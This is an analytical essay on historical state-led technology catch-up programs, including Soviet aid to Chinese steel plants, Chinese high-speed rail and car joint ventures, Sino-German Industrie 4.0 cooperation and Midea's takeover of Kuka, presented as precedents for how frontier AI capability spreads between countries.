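# State-led industrial catch-up programs as precedent for the spread of frontier AI

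## What it means for a state to close a technology gap

A country catches up in a technology when it becomes able to do what the leading countries already do. Firms do much of this without a government plan, by buying foreign machines, hiring foreign engineers and taking rivals' products apart. In state-led catch-up, a government picks the industries and tries to speed up the process. The Soviet Union bought designs for entire steel plants from American engineering firms around 1930. Japan and South Korea later protected and financed their own chipmakers, and in 2015 China published Made in China 2025, a plan for ten advanced industries. Governments now want to do the same in frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day. American limits on selling advanced chips to China rest partly on the belief that a lead in AI can last, and past industrial catch-up is one of the few sources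 of evidence on whether it can.

### Frontier, lag and gap

The technology frontier is the best performance anyone has achieved in a given technology by a given date. There are two ways to measure a country's distance from it. The time lag is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level of performance. The performance gap is the difference between their performance on the same date. One can shrink while the other grows, though people often treat them as one quantity.

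Suppose the leading country's best aircraft engine delivers 100 horsepower in year 0 and gains 10 horsepower a year through year 4. A new design then doubles the engine's power in year 5 and again in year 6, after which gains return to 10 horsepower a year. A second country is also building engines.

| Year | Leader's best engine | Follower's best engine | Time lag | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
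| 4 | 140 hp | 110 hp | 3 years | 30 hp |
| 6 | 560 hp | 140 hp | 2 years | 420 hp |
| 10 | 600 hp | 560 hp | 4 years | 40 hp |

Between years 4 and 6, the follower's lag in years shrinks, but it falls far behind in horsepower. Over the next four years, the horsepower gap almost closes while the lag doubles. In year 6, the follower's industry minister would cite the lag as progress, while its air force would worry about the gap. The lag measures how long ago the leader had an engine as good as the follower's current one, which can differ from the time the follower needs to catch up. In year 6 the lag is two years, but the follower takes four more years to match the engine the leader has then.

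Economists have measured such lags for real technologies. In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) calculated, for ten major technologies in 185 countries, how many years earlier the United States had reached the same intensity of use. Vietnam, for example, had as many personal computers per head in 1994 as the United States had in 1980, a lag of 14 years (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*).

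The same three economists, who work at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, also found in two centuries of data that the lag in adopting technologies could shrink while the gap in using them grew. For technologies that appeared before 1990, developing countries took up each later invention sooner, and their delay shrank faster than that of rich countries. Yet the intensity with which they used a technology, relative to rich countries, fell by about 0.3 percent for each later year of invention. For mobile phone networks from the 1990s onwards, however, the gap in use narrowed. These figures describe the use of a technology, not the ability to make it, and only 57 percent of the estimates for pairs of country and technology passed the study's own tests of plausibility and precision. Still, the direction of the pre-1990 result suggests that a shorter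 lag does not necessarily mean a smaller gap.

### Dating a catch-up

"They have caught up" can refer to any of three events, and accounts of catch-up often merge them.

A follower has a first working copy when it makes one example that performs roughly as well as the leader's did, whatever the cost. A laboratory that gets one good chip from a wafer of a hundred has reached this stage. Volume production begins when output is large, reliable and cheap enough for the technology to be used at scale, which for the laboratory means getting most of the chips on a wafer to work. Parity comes when the follower's best matches the leader's current best. If the follower then pulls ahead, it has leadership, and its products define the frontier.

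Years or decades can separate these events. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) reports that some inventions took decades to reach even one percent of their market: about 20 years for nuclear power in France, more than half a century for solar panels, and six decades for direct reduced iron, a way of making iron without a blast furnace. These intervals start at the original invention, so they include the time inventors spent making the technology work well, and a follower who begins with a finished design should skip part of that time. Still, the intervals show that a working example is little evidence that wide use will soon follow.

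The order of events can also vary. A country that buys a complete foreign factory may get its first working example and its volume production within months of each other, then never reach parity because its engineers learned to run the plant but not to design the next one. Dating each historical episode by the same events, where the record permits, makes it possible to compare a steel mill with a memory chip or a bomb.

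### Why coming late can help

The best-known argument that latecomers have an advantage comes from Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard. Karl Marx had written that the advanced industrial country shows the backward one its own future. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, called this a half-truth. He argued that a backward country's development may differ in kind "by the very virtue of its backwardness", and that one difference is speed. The latecomer can adopt the newest techniques directly, without repeating the work and mistakes that went into discovering them. It also has fewer owners of old equipment with a reason to resist. Later writers call these the advantages of backwardness.

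Gerschenkron's latecomers also lacked things that the pioneers had, so they needed substitutes. In his account, German investment banks supplied capital that British industry had raised for itself, and in Russia, which started from further behind, the state supplied it through its budget. In *Alexander Gerschenkron*, Fishlow (2003) interprets the theory to mean that the state in a follower country makes up for missing capital, skills and technological capacity. Most state-led programs rest on this idea, whether or not the officials in charge knew of Gerschenkron.

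Most poor countries have not caught up despite this advantage. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) includes the advantage in a formal model where followers eventually grow at the leader's pace but remain behind. How far behind depends on education, management, institutions and credit. For any program, it is therefore useful to ask what stops the country from using the techniques available to it. Two obstacles matter most for what follows.

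### Absorptive capacity

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about the subject. Their evidence included a psychology experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. They also cited studies of industry, which found that firms doing their own research were better at using other people's.

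Research that only repeats foreign results may be what allows a country's engineers to understand the next foreign result, even if it can look like waste to a government. Delay also matters for governments, since Cohen and Levinthal warned that a firm that fails to invest early in a field may lose its chance of ever becoming competent in it. A few experts who follow outside research cannot absorb it for everyone else, because the colleagues they inform need enough background to understand it.

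Extending the idea from students to firms is an analogy, and extending it from firms to nations is another, though Cohen and Levinthal do cite Japan as a nation that drew heavily on outside knowledge. A state has tools that a firm lacks, such as universities and the power to send thousands of people abroad to study. But it also has more difficulty getting what one institute learns into a factory under a different ministry.

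### Know-how

The other obstacle is that some knowledge is hard to write down. As the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His example in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) is the cyclist who keeps his balance but cannot explain how, or explains it quite wrongly. A teacher can give instructions, but the pupil has to find the knack for himself. Doctors learn diagnosis at the bedside for the same reason. In a passage from his earlier book *Personal Knowledge*, reproduced in *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026), Polanyi wrote that even making steel or cloth involves some know-how that nobody can specify, and that the quality of the product depends on it.

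Know-how here means practical skill that trained people have and that machines, drawings and files do not contain. The usual inference is that it spreads only when those people move. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, collects cases from physics that support this. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence and his group published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, yet laboratories elsewhere often could not build one without hiring one of his students. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, the first. Their first two test bombs fizzled, and one failed to knock over its tower. This was partly because Livermore was trying novel designs, so the case is an imperfect comparison for a state that only copies.

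The same article also shows the limits of this inference. Soviet bomb makers had detailed plans from a spy, Klaus Fuchs, but little access to the people behind them. They still managed to build a whole nuclear industry, working out the missing skills for themselves, in four years, slightly longer than the American original took. Britain had its own scientists at Los Alamos during the war, but their skills did not supply an industry, and Britain also had to reconstruct much of the work after American law cut off cooperation in 1946. Dennis concludes that a lack of know-how probably will not stop a determined program, but makes early failures more frequent and adds cost and time.

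Know-how also gets built into equipment as a technology ages. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on the one technician skilled enough to do it, whereas now laboratories buy a machine. Late followers may therefore need less tacit skill than early ones, an advantage of backwardness that does not follow from Polanyi's argument alone.

### The factory and the blueprint in AI

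Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and specialised chips supply most of it. Like a factory, it is physical and expensive, and it depends on the few plants able to make the best chips. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in files, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. Weights are more like a blueprint, and they fit the definition of explicit knowledge that Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* takes from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, two scholars of nuclear weapons design: information that people can store, copy and transfer by impersonal means, such as computer files.

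A blueprint describes a product that somebody still has to build, whereas a copied weights file is the product once it is loaded onto suitable chips. A follower who obtains the file has a first working copy almost at once, while the Soviet Union needed four years of construction. Serving a whole economy of users, the equivalent of volume production, still requires a lot of compute. Training a better successor does too, and it also takes know-how that the file does not contain.

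### How far a precedent carries

A single well-documented case can refute a claim that something cannot happen. The Soviet bomb shows that secrecy alone does not preserve a monopoly, and Livermore's fizzles show that documents are not enough. A case can also reveal a mechanism, such as the need for a supplier industry that the planners had overlooked. Estimating how often state programs work is much harder because it requires the failures as well, and those are underrepresented. Historians and governments return to Japanese chips because Japanese firms became formidable. Far fewer people write about a ministry that spent ten years producing a mediocre machine tool and then dropped it. Governments also tend to back industries that already look promising, which makes their programs look more effective than they are.

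Some of the growth during a catch-up program would have happened anyway. Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, looked at a century of productivity figures for a group of industrialised countries and confirmed that the laggards tended to grow faster. But the rate at which they converged varied, and it was markedly strong only in the first quarter-century after the Second World War. A program launched in 1955 thus benefited from favourable conditions, as did countries with quite different policies. Crediting the program requires a comparison, ideally with similar industries that got no help. Abramovitz's sample is also limited to countries that had industrialised by the time he wrote, so it leaves out those that tried and failed.

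Whether a follower has closed a gap is hard to judge because the leader keeps improving. In the engine example, a follower that set itself the leader's 140 horsepower as a target in year 4 would have hit it on schedule in year 6. Officials would have reported a success, even though the follower was by then 420 horsepower behind. Leaders also respond to being chased, by spending more or by cutting off sales, so a method that worked before the leader was alarmed may fail afterward.

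Adoption lags vary more by technology than by country. Fink and colleagues found that the technology alone accounted for about 58 percent of the variation, and the country for about 28 percent. Much of the technology effect probably reflects date, since later inventions have spread faster nearly everywhere. The average lag was 117 years for mechanical spindles, which date from 1779, and two years for fourth-generation mobile networks. A lag measured in the steel industry of the 1930s therefore cannot be used directly to estimate the lag in years for AI in the 2020s, even where the obstacles are the same.

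## Buying technology: turnkey factories, licences and joint ventures

The most direct way to close a technology gap is to buy the technology from those who already have it. The follower country offers money or access to its consumers, and receives some mix of machines, drawings and training. The most complete purchase is a turnkey factory, which the supplier designs, equips and hands over ready to run. A licence gives the buyer the right to make a product, and usually the drawings for it. In a joint venture, a foreign firm and a local one own a factory together, and the local firm hopes to learn from its partner.

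A turnkey factory, licence or joint venture can give the follower a first working copy of a technology within a few years. After that, the buyer's engineers either learn the design well enough to improve on it or go back to the supplier for the next one. Suppliers usually prefer that they come back, because this keeps a customer and avoids creating a competitor, so much of the bargaining is over how much the supplier will teach. China has made such deals in several forms since 1950, and economists have measured some of the results unusually well.

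### The 156 Projects

In February 1950, China's new Communist government signed a treaty of alliance with the Soviet Union. Over the next seven years, the two governments agreed on a set of large projects, mostly in heavy industry, many of them copies of existing Soviet factories. They became known as the 156 projects, after the number planned, though the final number was 139 or 149, depending on the count. The program was worth about $80 billion in 2020 prices, or nearly 46 percent of China's GDP in 1949. China bought most of it. The Soviet Union made no grants, charged world prices for the equipment and lent China a tenth of what China had requested.

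As part of the package, Soviet experts were supposed to spend about three years in each plant. They taught mathematics, physics and chemistry to engineers and planning and quality control to supervisors, and showed technicians how to run the new machines.

Machines and training normally arrive together, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters. In the Soviet program in China, unplanned delays and the end of the alliance separated them. Soviet factories could not keep up with Chinese orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of the equipment. The experts first had to learn to use machines that were new even in the Soviet Union, and then had to wait for interpreters who were struggling with Chinese. Meanwhile, the Chinese plants started up with old domestic equipment. In July 1960, after the alliance collapsed, Moscow recalled its experts and stopped deliveries.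 *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) finds that, by then, 98 of the program's 304 steel plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

Three of the projects, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were supposed to copy the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. A fire destroyed Taiyuan's furnace before delivery, and the Soviet Union never replaced it. Baotou and Tangshan received theirs, but the Soviet experts did not reach China until 1958, and Moscow recalled them when they had trained only Baotou's workers. Gardner Clark, an American scholar of the steel industry who visited in the early 1960s, found high-quality steel and systematic quality control at Baotou. At Tangshan he saw workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking", and an enormous amount of scrap. Taiyuan was still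 using its old equipment.

Across all 304 plants, those with only Soviet machines produced no more steel in the first two years than those with neither machines nor training, probably because nobody had shown the workers how to use the machines. By the seventh year they were 12 percent ahead, but this advantage then shrank and was gone after about 20 years. Plants that also received training were 8 percent ahead of the machine-only plants within two years, 19 percent ahead within 20, and 49 percent ahead after 40.

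These comparisons are valid only if luck decided which group each plant ended up in. The evidence that it did is fairly strong. In the five years before the transfers, output in the three groups moved in parallel, and the groups had similar workforces and access to coal. Each shipment was meant for the copy of a particular Soviet plant, so Beijing could not easily send the best machines to the plants it favoured. Managers in a planned economy had reasons to inflate their figures, but their customers were other state firms, which could check what arrived. Inflated reports would also produce this pattern only if the trained plants exaggerated more with each decade.

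Some of what the experts taught was mundane. One method of sampling hot metal cut the time to determine its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch while they were still making it. Trained plants also did more preventive maintenance, lost fewer hours to breakdowns and scrapped less of their output. A manual could have described much of this. The training combined explicit instruction with practice at the furnace, and the results do not show how much of the gain came from know-how that can't be written down.

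### What happened around the plants

Other research on the same program is much less favourable. *Industrial clusters in the long run* (Heblich, Seror and colleagues, 2026) found that counties hosting the Soviet-aided plants were 80 percent more productive than similar counties in 1982, but 20 percent less productive by 2010. The plants mostly stayed productive, and the decline came from other manufacturers nearby, which were less efficient and less innovative than comparable firms elsewhere and charged higher markups. Many had become suppliers or customers of the big plant and had little reason to try anything new, while some potential founders of other companies left.

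Heblich and colleagues used the threat of American bombing to separate the effect of a plant from the effect of its location. Chinese generals helped choose the sites and preferred places that fighters from Soviet and North Korean airbases could protect. Among counties equally suitable on economic grounds, the protected ones were therefore more likely to get a plant. After 1960 the Soviet bases became a threat and the safe areas changed, so the analysis also controls for which areas were exposed later. This method could mislead if distance from the airbases also reflects distance from the coast, where China later grew fastest. Heblich and colleagues report that the result holds after they adjust for travel costs to the main ports.

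Giorcelli and Li compare plants within the program to find out what training added, while Heblich and colleagues compare places with and without a plant, regardless of whether its engineers had Soviet teachers. Their results are compatible because a trained plant can outperform an untrained one even if both are bad for their neighbours. The findings on suppliers can also be reconciled. Giorcelli and Li found that firms linked to trained plants produced about 20 percent more than firms linked to machine-only plants, but both groups depend on a Soviet-aided plant. Heblich and colleagues compare such firms with similar ones in counties that never had a Soviet-aided plant.

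Like Heblich and colleagues, Jin (2021), in *The Legacies of the Soviet Influence in the 1950s*, found that the 156 Projects made local firms less innovative in the long run. Jin attributed this to weaker incentive pay, which the firms had adopted along with Soviet management methods. Attributing all of it to pay takes stronger assumptions, because a statistical model has to separate the effect of pay from every other channel. If Jin is right, foreign teachers can also pass on management practices that reduce innovation.

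Whether the program paid off depends on which years and effects are counted. Giorcelli and Li estimate that benefits were 2.65 times costs from 1952 to 1978, but they count everything the projects added to GDP as a gain, and their period ends before the local decline began. A government that mainly wanted a steel industry might not care much about the decline. In 2022, six of the world's ten largest steel producers were Chinese, and five of those six came from clusters where Soviet experts had trained the workforce.

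### High-speed rail

China's purchase of high-speed trains half a century later is the best-known case of a buyer that insisted on learning the technology. Before 2004, Chinese manufacturers could not produce trains that ran faster than 200 kilometres an hour. That January, the State Council, China's cabinet, approved a long-term railway plan and told the Ministry of Railways to import foreign technology, absorb it and eventually replace it with Chinese designs. From 2004 to 2008, the ministry bought from Bombardier of Canada, Kawasaki of Japan, Siemens of Germany and Alstom of France. Their joint ventures with Chinese firms produced four families of trains, one designed for 350 kilometres an hour.

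Chen and Tang (2025), in *When China's Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn't*, credit the railway ministry's control over the whole industry. In 2005 the ministry took purchasing rights away from the regional railway bureaus, which left foreign firms with a single customer. It bought only from joint ventures, assessed whether the Chinese partner had mastered the technology, and refused to pay if the transfer had failed. Siemens, Kawasaki and the others were competing to supply what would become the world's largest high-speed network, and this drove prices down. The price of the Siemens train that China bought in 2005 fell from 350 million to 250 million yuan per train, and the technology fee fell from 390 million to 80 million euros.

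The foreign firms handed over trains and advanced manufacturing methods. It is harder to document what they kept, but the later work of Chinese engineers gives some indication. The engineers improved their design skills by reverse engineering, which suggests they knew how to build the trains before they understood the reasons for the design. A second phase began in February 2008, when the railway and science ministries launched a joint plan for Chinese firms to design trains themselves. In 2015 the firms introduced a 350-kilometre-an-hour train built to Chinese technical standards. Chen and Tang place breakthroughs in several core systems after that date, including braking, the train's computer network, and the equipment that converts electric power for the motors, so the original contracts had probably not conveyed these in full.

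China produced high-speed trains in volume long before it was independent of foreign technology. Its own 350-kilometre-an-hour design arrived at least seven years after its factories began working on a foreign one. China had 285 high-speed trainsets in 2009 and 3,241 in 2020, and by 2022 it had 42,000 kilometres of high-speed line, about 61 percent of the world's total.

The ministry had long run its own research institutes and engineering companies, and it had already sponsored a Chinese-designed fast train called China Star. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that prior knowledge determines how much a buyer can absorb. So a country with the same bargaining power but no railway engineers could not expect the same result.

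### Market for technology: cars

To sell in China, foreign firms in strategic sectors such as the car industry had to form joint ventures with state-owned partners and share their technology. The Monkey Cage's *U.S. trade negotiators want to end China's forced tech transfers* (2019) traces this strategy, which went by the slogan "market for technology", to Deng Xiaoping in the early 1980s.

The idea of a joint venture came from Thomas Murphy, the head of General Motors, who suggested it to officials in Beijing in October 1978. Deng liked it, but GM's board refused to invest. American Motors formed the first car joint venture in 1983 and Volkswagen the second in 1984. Both companies taught their Chinese partners very little. Foreign firms avoided import tariffs of around 200 percent on finished cars by shipping complete kits of parts, often for outdated models, for Chinese workers to assemble.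 In 1994 the government banned kit assembly, required joint ventures to set up research centres, encouraged the use of local parts and capped the foreign share at 50 percent, a limit that lasted until 2022 for passenger cars.

*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys in which the consultancy J.D. Power asked new owners about defects in their cars to determine whether the partners learned anything. The table shows the average number of defects per 100 cars in the first 90 days.

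| Maker | 2001–2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 |
| Their Chinese partners' own brands | 485 | 123 |
| Chinese carmakers with no foreign partner | 348 | 133 |

All the firms improved, so averages alone cannot show what the partnerships contributed. Bai and colleagues instead compared the firms' relative strengths. BMW's joint venture made cars with relatively good engines, and Toyota's made cars with relatively good interiors. If BMW's Chinese partner also did relatively well on engines in the cars it designed alone, and Toyota's partner did so on interiors, knowledge had probably passed from the joint ventures to the partners. Many pairs of firms fit this pattern, but the effect was small. Bai and colleagues calculate that the ownership tie accounted for 8.3 percent of the partners' improvement between 2001 and 2014, or 31 of the 375 defects per 100 cars that they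 eliminated.

Workers who changed jobs seem to have carried much of the knowledge with them. Among those who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker, 27 percent went to the joint venture's own partner, about three times the share expected by chance. This extra movement to partners was associated with about a third of the knowledge spillover, and shared parts suppliers with another seventh. These are correlations, and the job histories come from LinkedIn, which few assembly workers use.

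The 8.3 percent is a lower bound on the benefits of foreign carmakers' presence, because it leaves out whatever the whole industry learned from them, which could be a lot. *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer* (Jiang et al., 2018) found that across Chinese industries, joint ventures brought other firms in the same industry perhaps twice the benefit that wholly foreign-owned investment did. But the 8.3 percent figure undercuts the idea that sharing ownership with a foreign firm is a particularly good way to acquire its skills. At the end of 2014, Chinese carmakers with no foreign partner were only slightly behind those that had one.

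The policy also failed to produce a leading maker of petrol cars. The usual explanation is that the joint ventures were too profitable. In 2011, 98 percent of sales at Dongfeng, a large state-owned group, came from its joint ventures, and 60 percent of sales at SAIC came from cars made with GM and Volkswagen, according to Schmitt (2012), in *Former Chinese Minster*. He Guangyuan, a former machinery minister, compared the policy to opium. Howell (2018), in *Joint ventures and technology adoption*, tested this explanation using new fuel-economy standards, which forced carmakers to adopt better technology or make worse cars. Firms with joint ventures cut the quality and price of their cars relative to firms without them. A good car of their own would have taken sales from the foreign models that earned their profits. Managers of state-owned carmakers were also accountable for annual production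 and sales targets, which the foreign models already met.

The foreign firms kept control of the next generation of technology. Joint ventures usually sold modified versions of existing foreign models, according to Caixin's *China's EV Whiz Kids Are Flipping the Script on Joint Ventures* (2024). Rhodium Group's *The Hangover* estimates that only 37 percent of Toyota's Chinese profits in 2019 came from its joint ventures, while most of the rest came from exported cars, parts and royalties. This arrangement benefited the companies, but not necessarily their home countries. Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimate that joint ventures in China helped large American firms at the expense of smaller ones and of workers' wages, and that banning the ventures from 1999 onwards would have raised American welfare by 1.2 percent.

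Chen and Tang attribute the difference between trains and cars to coordination, because several ministries and many local governments shared responsibility for cars and none of them could discipline the industry. This is plausible, but it rests on two cases that also differ in the number of buyers, which no ministry could have changed. Trains had one buyer and cars had millions, so nobody could withhold payment from Volkswagen until its partner had learned to design an engine. Easy profits cannot be the whole explanation, because the independent Chinese carmakers had no joint-venture income to protect and still did not become leaders in petrol cars. They were decades behind in a mature technology, and Chinese brands have since gained most of their ground with electric vehicles.

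### Machines without trained people

The steel plants that received only machines lost their advantage because the machines became obsolete. By the late 1960s, steelmakers abroad were switching to the basic oxygen process, which blows oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon, and to continuous casting, which shapes molten metal without first pouring it into separate moulds. China had almost no access to foreign suppliers at the time, but the plants whose staff had been trained developed and adopted both techniques. Plants that had received only machines were no more likely to use either technique than plants that had received nothing.

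The experts had encouraged the plants they trained to set up research laboratories. Those plants went on to open their own schools for technicians, which were especially useful when the Cultural Revolution suspended most higher education. After China opened to trade in 1978, the trained plants bought 17 percent less foreign equipment to replace existing machines than the plants that had received only machines, and 20 percent more to add to them. So the main long-run benefit of training was that plants could build or choose their next machines. No plant received training without machines, though, so the results do not show that training alone would have been worth much. Trained people also need an employer who wants to use what they know, as the car industry showed.

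In AI, the closest equivalent of a Soviet furnace is an advanced chip, which also becomes obsolete and loses much of its value without people who know how to use it. The Sino-Soviet split of 1960 affected the steel plants like a sudden export ban, and the plants that had received training coped well, partly because they could afford the next generation of equipment. Developing the basic oxygen process cost about 26 million yuan and a continuous casting furnace about 44 million, while a typical plant in the program kept roughly 8 to 18 million yuan of its profits each year. It could therefore have paid for either with at most six years of retained profits. Developing a successor to an advanced AI chip requires an entire supply chain, including machines that very few companies in the world can make, so a ban on chips could hurt even a country with excellent AI engineers.

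## Partnerships and takeovers: Germany's Industrie 4.0 and China

The car joint ventures taught Chinese firms less than Beijing had hoped, partly because the foreign partners decided what to share. In the 2010s, China tried two other ways of getting German manufacturing technology. Its ministries and standards bodies agreed to work with Germany on networked factories, and its companies began buying German engineering firms outright. Both happened in the same years and partly in the same industry, so the results of cooperation and ownership can be compared.

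### A German idea in Chinese plans

Industrie 4.0 is Germany's program for factories in which machines, workpieces and suppliers exchange data over networks. The name refers to a fourth industrial revolution, after steam, electricity and electronics. The government adopted the idea in the early 2010s, and a working group's 2013 report made it known abroad. Henning Kagermann, a former head of the software company SAP, was one of the report's main authors. The German engineering academy acatech, where he was also president, expected the internet to connect supply, manufacturing, maintenance, delivery and customer service. If a customer orders an unusual gearbox from a conventional plant, people have to reprogram the machines, order parts and find a slot in the schedule. In a networked plant, the order would trigger most of these steps, which would make very small batches affordable.

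Chinese officials were already worried about the future of their low-cost factories, and Industrie 4.0 offered an answer. The term became fashionable in Chinese industry, and Made in China 2025 followed two years after the German report. Mischer writes in *Made in China 2025*, a commentary for the Berlin research institute MERICS, that the Chinese plan initially aimed to avoid the middle-income trap, in which growth stalls before a country becomes wealthy. Planners also singled out Germany as a partner. ETMM, a trade magazine for toolmakers, described a Chinese planning document whose entire fourth chapter dealt with cooperation with Germany, the only foreign country in it.

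The two governments wanted different things from networked factories. Germany was already among the leaders in machine tools and factory software, and its planners hoped that cooperation would strengthen German companies in the Chinese market. Chinese factories that connected their machines in the German way were likely to buy more German machines. Beijing wanted Chinese firms to make the machines, and it set a goal of 70 percent self-sufficiency in basic components and materials, according to *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. A Chinese plant that installed a Siemens control system brought Siemens revenue and modernised Chinese industry, so the two aims would conflict only when a Chinese firm could make a comparable system.

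### Standards, roadmaps and pilot projects

In October 2014, the German and Chinese governments adopted an innovation cooperation plan that included Industrie 4.0. Germany's economy ministry and China's industry ministry signed a memorandum on intelligent manufacturing in July 2015, and the following year the German side assigned its implementation to GIZ, the German government's international cooperation agency. The two countries' research ministries issued their own statement. In January 2017, China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2017) sponsored a workshop in Beijing to connect Made in China 2025 with Industrie 4.0.

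Much of the technical work concerned standards, because machines from different makers can work together only if they describe themselves and format their data in the same way. Engineers therefore draw up a reference architecture, which maps every component of a networked factory, from a single sensor to the whole company, and defines how the components relate. Germany's planners wanted to promote theirs, RAMI 4.0, in international standards bodies, and China drew up its own. If the two architectures did not match, a German machine might need costly adaptation before it could work in a Chinese plant.

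A working group under the Sino-German standards commission has tried to prevent this. About 100 people from ministries, companies and research institutes attended its July 2021 meeting, according to SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China. They discussed network communication, IT security, industrial uses of AI and digital twins, which are data models of physical machines. The group was still active four years later. SESEC's *16th Sino-German Intelligent Manufacturing/Industry 4.0 Standardization Meeting in 2025* lists a roadmap for network communication and a joint white paper on security among its results.

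German and Chinese institutions also set up joint research projects. Fraunhofer IAO's *German-Chinese cooperation gets underway* (2016) announced an agreement with a Chinese state laboratory to work on smart factories and virtual product development. A Sino-German factory automation platform studied how to quickly produce ever smaller batches, down to a single item.

German firms gained a say in the rules of a very large market. In *More efforts needed to boost Sino-German ties on Industry 4.0* (Ma, 2020), Clas Neumann, a senior manager at SAP, said that common standards would make it easier to apply German innovations in China and Chinese ones abroad. However, acatech found considerable uncertainty among German businesses about which areas were suitable for cooperation.

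China gained a planning concept and regular access to the people who had developed it. It is harder to show that it also gained manufacturing technology. Roadmaps and white papers are evidence that engineers agreed on concepts, but not that any Chinese factory improved. Siemens shared its views on how machines should communicate, but not the technology in the controllers it sells. Blaugher and colleagues report that a decade after the memorandum, Chinese makers of computer-controlled machine tools still relied on Siemens and the Japanese firm Fanuc for operating hardware and software.

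### Kuka

Kuka, a robot maker in Augsburg, Bavaria, was a showpiece of German industry. Angela Merkel and Barack Obama watched its robots at the Hanover trade fair in spring 2016. Weeks later Midea, a Chinese maker of washing machines and air conditioners that already owned 13.5 percent of Kuka, offered 115 euros a share for the rest. The offer valued Kuka at 4.6 billion euros. Robohub's *Midea now owns 85.69% of KUKA's shares* (2016) put the premium over the earlier share price at 58 percent.

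German politicians did not want the deal but found no way to stop it. According to the German broadcaster DW, economy minister Sigmar Gabriel tried to organise a rival bid by German and European investors. The government also tried to hold Midea to 49 percent, according to the trade magazine Drives & Controls. The IG Metall union wanted a 25.1 percent stake owned by Voith, an engineering group, to stay in German hands, but IndustryWeek's *Midea Snags Close to 86% Stake in Kuka Robotics* (2016) reported that no competing buyer came forward. Voith sold to Midea for about 1.2 billion euros. By the time Berlin announced that it would not open a formal review, Midea had some 95 percent of the shares. Kuka did sell its US aerospace business in December 2016 to satisfy American regulators.

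In return for the board's support, Midea signed an agreement that ran until the end of 2023. According to Evertiq's *KUKA signs investor agreement with Midea* (2016), Midea promised to keep Kuka's sites and jobs, respect the executive board's independence, and protect business partners' data. It also promised not to delist Kuka or seek a domination agreement, a German contract that lets a parent company give orders to a subsidiary. Midea said it would not force Kuka to share its intellectual property, according to *China's Midea tries to calm fears on bid for Germany's Kuka* (2016). The data clause mattered because a robot supplier learns in detail how its customers, many of them carmakers, run their production lines.

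In November 2021, Midea said it intended to buy out Kuka's remaining shareholders, and it completed the purchase about a year later at 80.77 euros a share, according to Gao's *Chinese home appliances giant Midea completes full takeover*. Despite the promise to keep it listed, Kuka then left the Frankfurt exchange more than a year before the agreement expired. Shareholders who had held on received 30 percent less than those who had sold in 2016. Delisting also reduced what outsiders could learn about the company.

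The job guarantee expired at the end of 2023. In February 2025, Kuka announced that it would cut about 400 of roughly 3,200 jobs in Augsburg. heise online's *German robotics company Kuka now plans to cut a total of 560* reported that the company later raised the number to 560 and that its chief executive said some work might move to Hungary. The Bavarian government's *Bayerns Wirtschaftsminister Aiwanger kommentiert den geplanten Stellenabbau beim Robotikunternehmen KUKA* (2025) attributed the cuts to weak demand from carmakers and tougher competition, mainly from Asia. In December 2025, management agreed with the union and the works council to rule out compulsory redundancies until July 2029 and keep Augsburg as the group's central European production site, in return for postponed pay rises (KUKA, *Tariff agreement*, 2025).

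Kuka made a profit of 58.7 million euros on revenue of about 3.9 billion in 2025, a margin of 1.5 percent, according to Dobler (2026) in *Warum bleiben Kuka von 3,9 Mrd. Euro nur 58,7 Millionen?*. The company reported record research spending of 213 million euros that year, and Chinese revenue above a billion euros for the first time. Midea has therefore not deprived Kuka of research money, although the total does not show how much of the research takes place in Augsburg. Ten years on, Vogler (2026) concluded in *Wie sich Kuka seit der Übernahme aus China verändert hat* that the fears of 2016 had so far not come true.

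Chinese planners' targets for 2025 included having one or two robot makers among the world's top five. China met that target only through its purchase of Kuka, which has 11.5 percent of the world market. Chinese engineers had not developed a robot business of that rank themselves. Blaugher and colleagues put the largest home-grown firms, Estun, Siasun and Efort, at under 2 percent each by value, and none of the three was close to Kuka's size nine years after the purchase.

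### Closing the door, partly

The Kuka sale changed how European governments treat foreign buyers. Myles (2026), an editor at the investment publication fDi Intelligence, quotes a Munich lawyer who traces nearly every European screening regime to the sale. Before the deal, she writes, Germany's screening team was known for clearing potentially sensitive military-related purchases in days. Now the first phase of a review can take months.

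Governments began stopping deals, at first under American pressure. In 2016 Fujian Grand Chip, a Chinese investor, tried to buy Aixtron, a German maker of chipmaking equipment. Berlin cleared the purchase, but US intelligence agencies objected, Washington blocked the sale of Aixtron's American business, and the takeover failed. According to the Centre for European Reform's *Europe's door to Chinese tech investment is still ajar*, Germany blocked Chinese purchases involving the semiconductor firms Elmos and ERS in 2022, and Britain intervened over the chip plant Newport Wafer Fab the same year. Italy and the Netherlands also intervened in chip deals.

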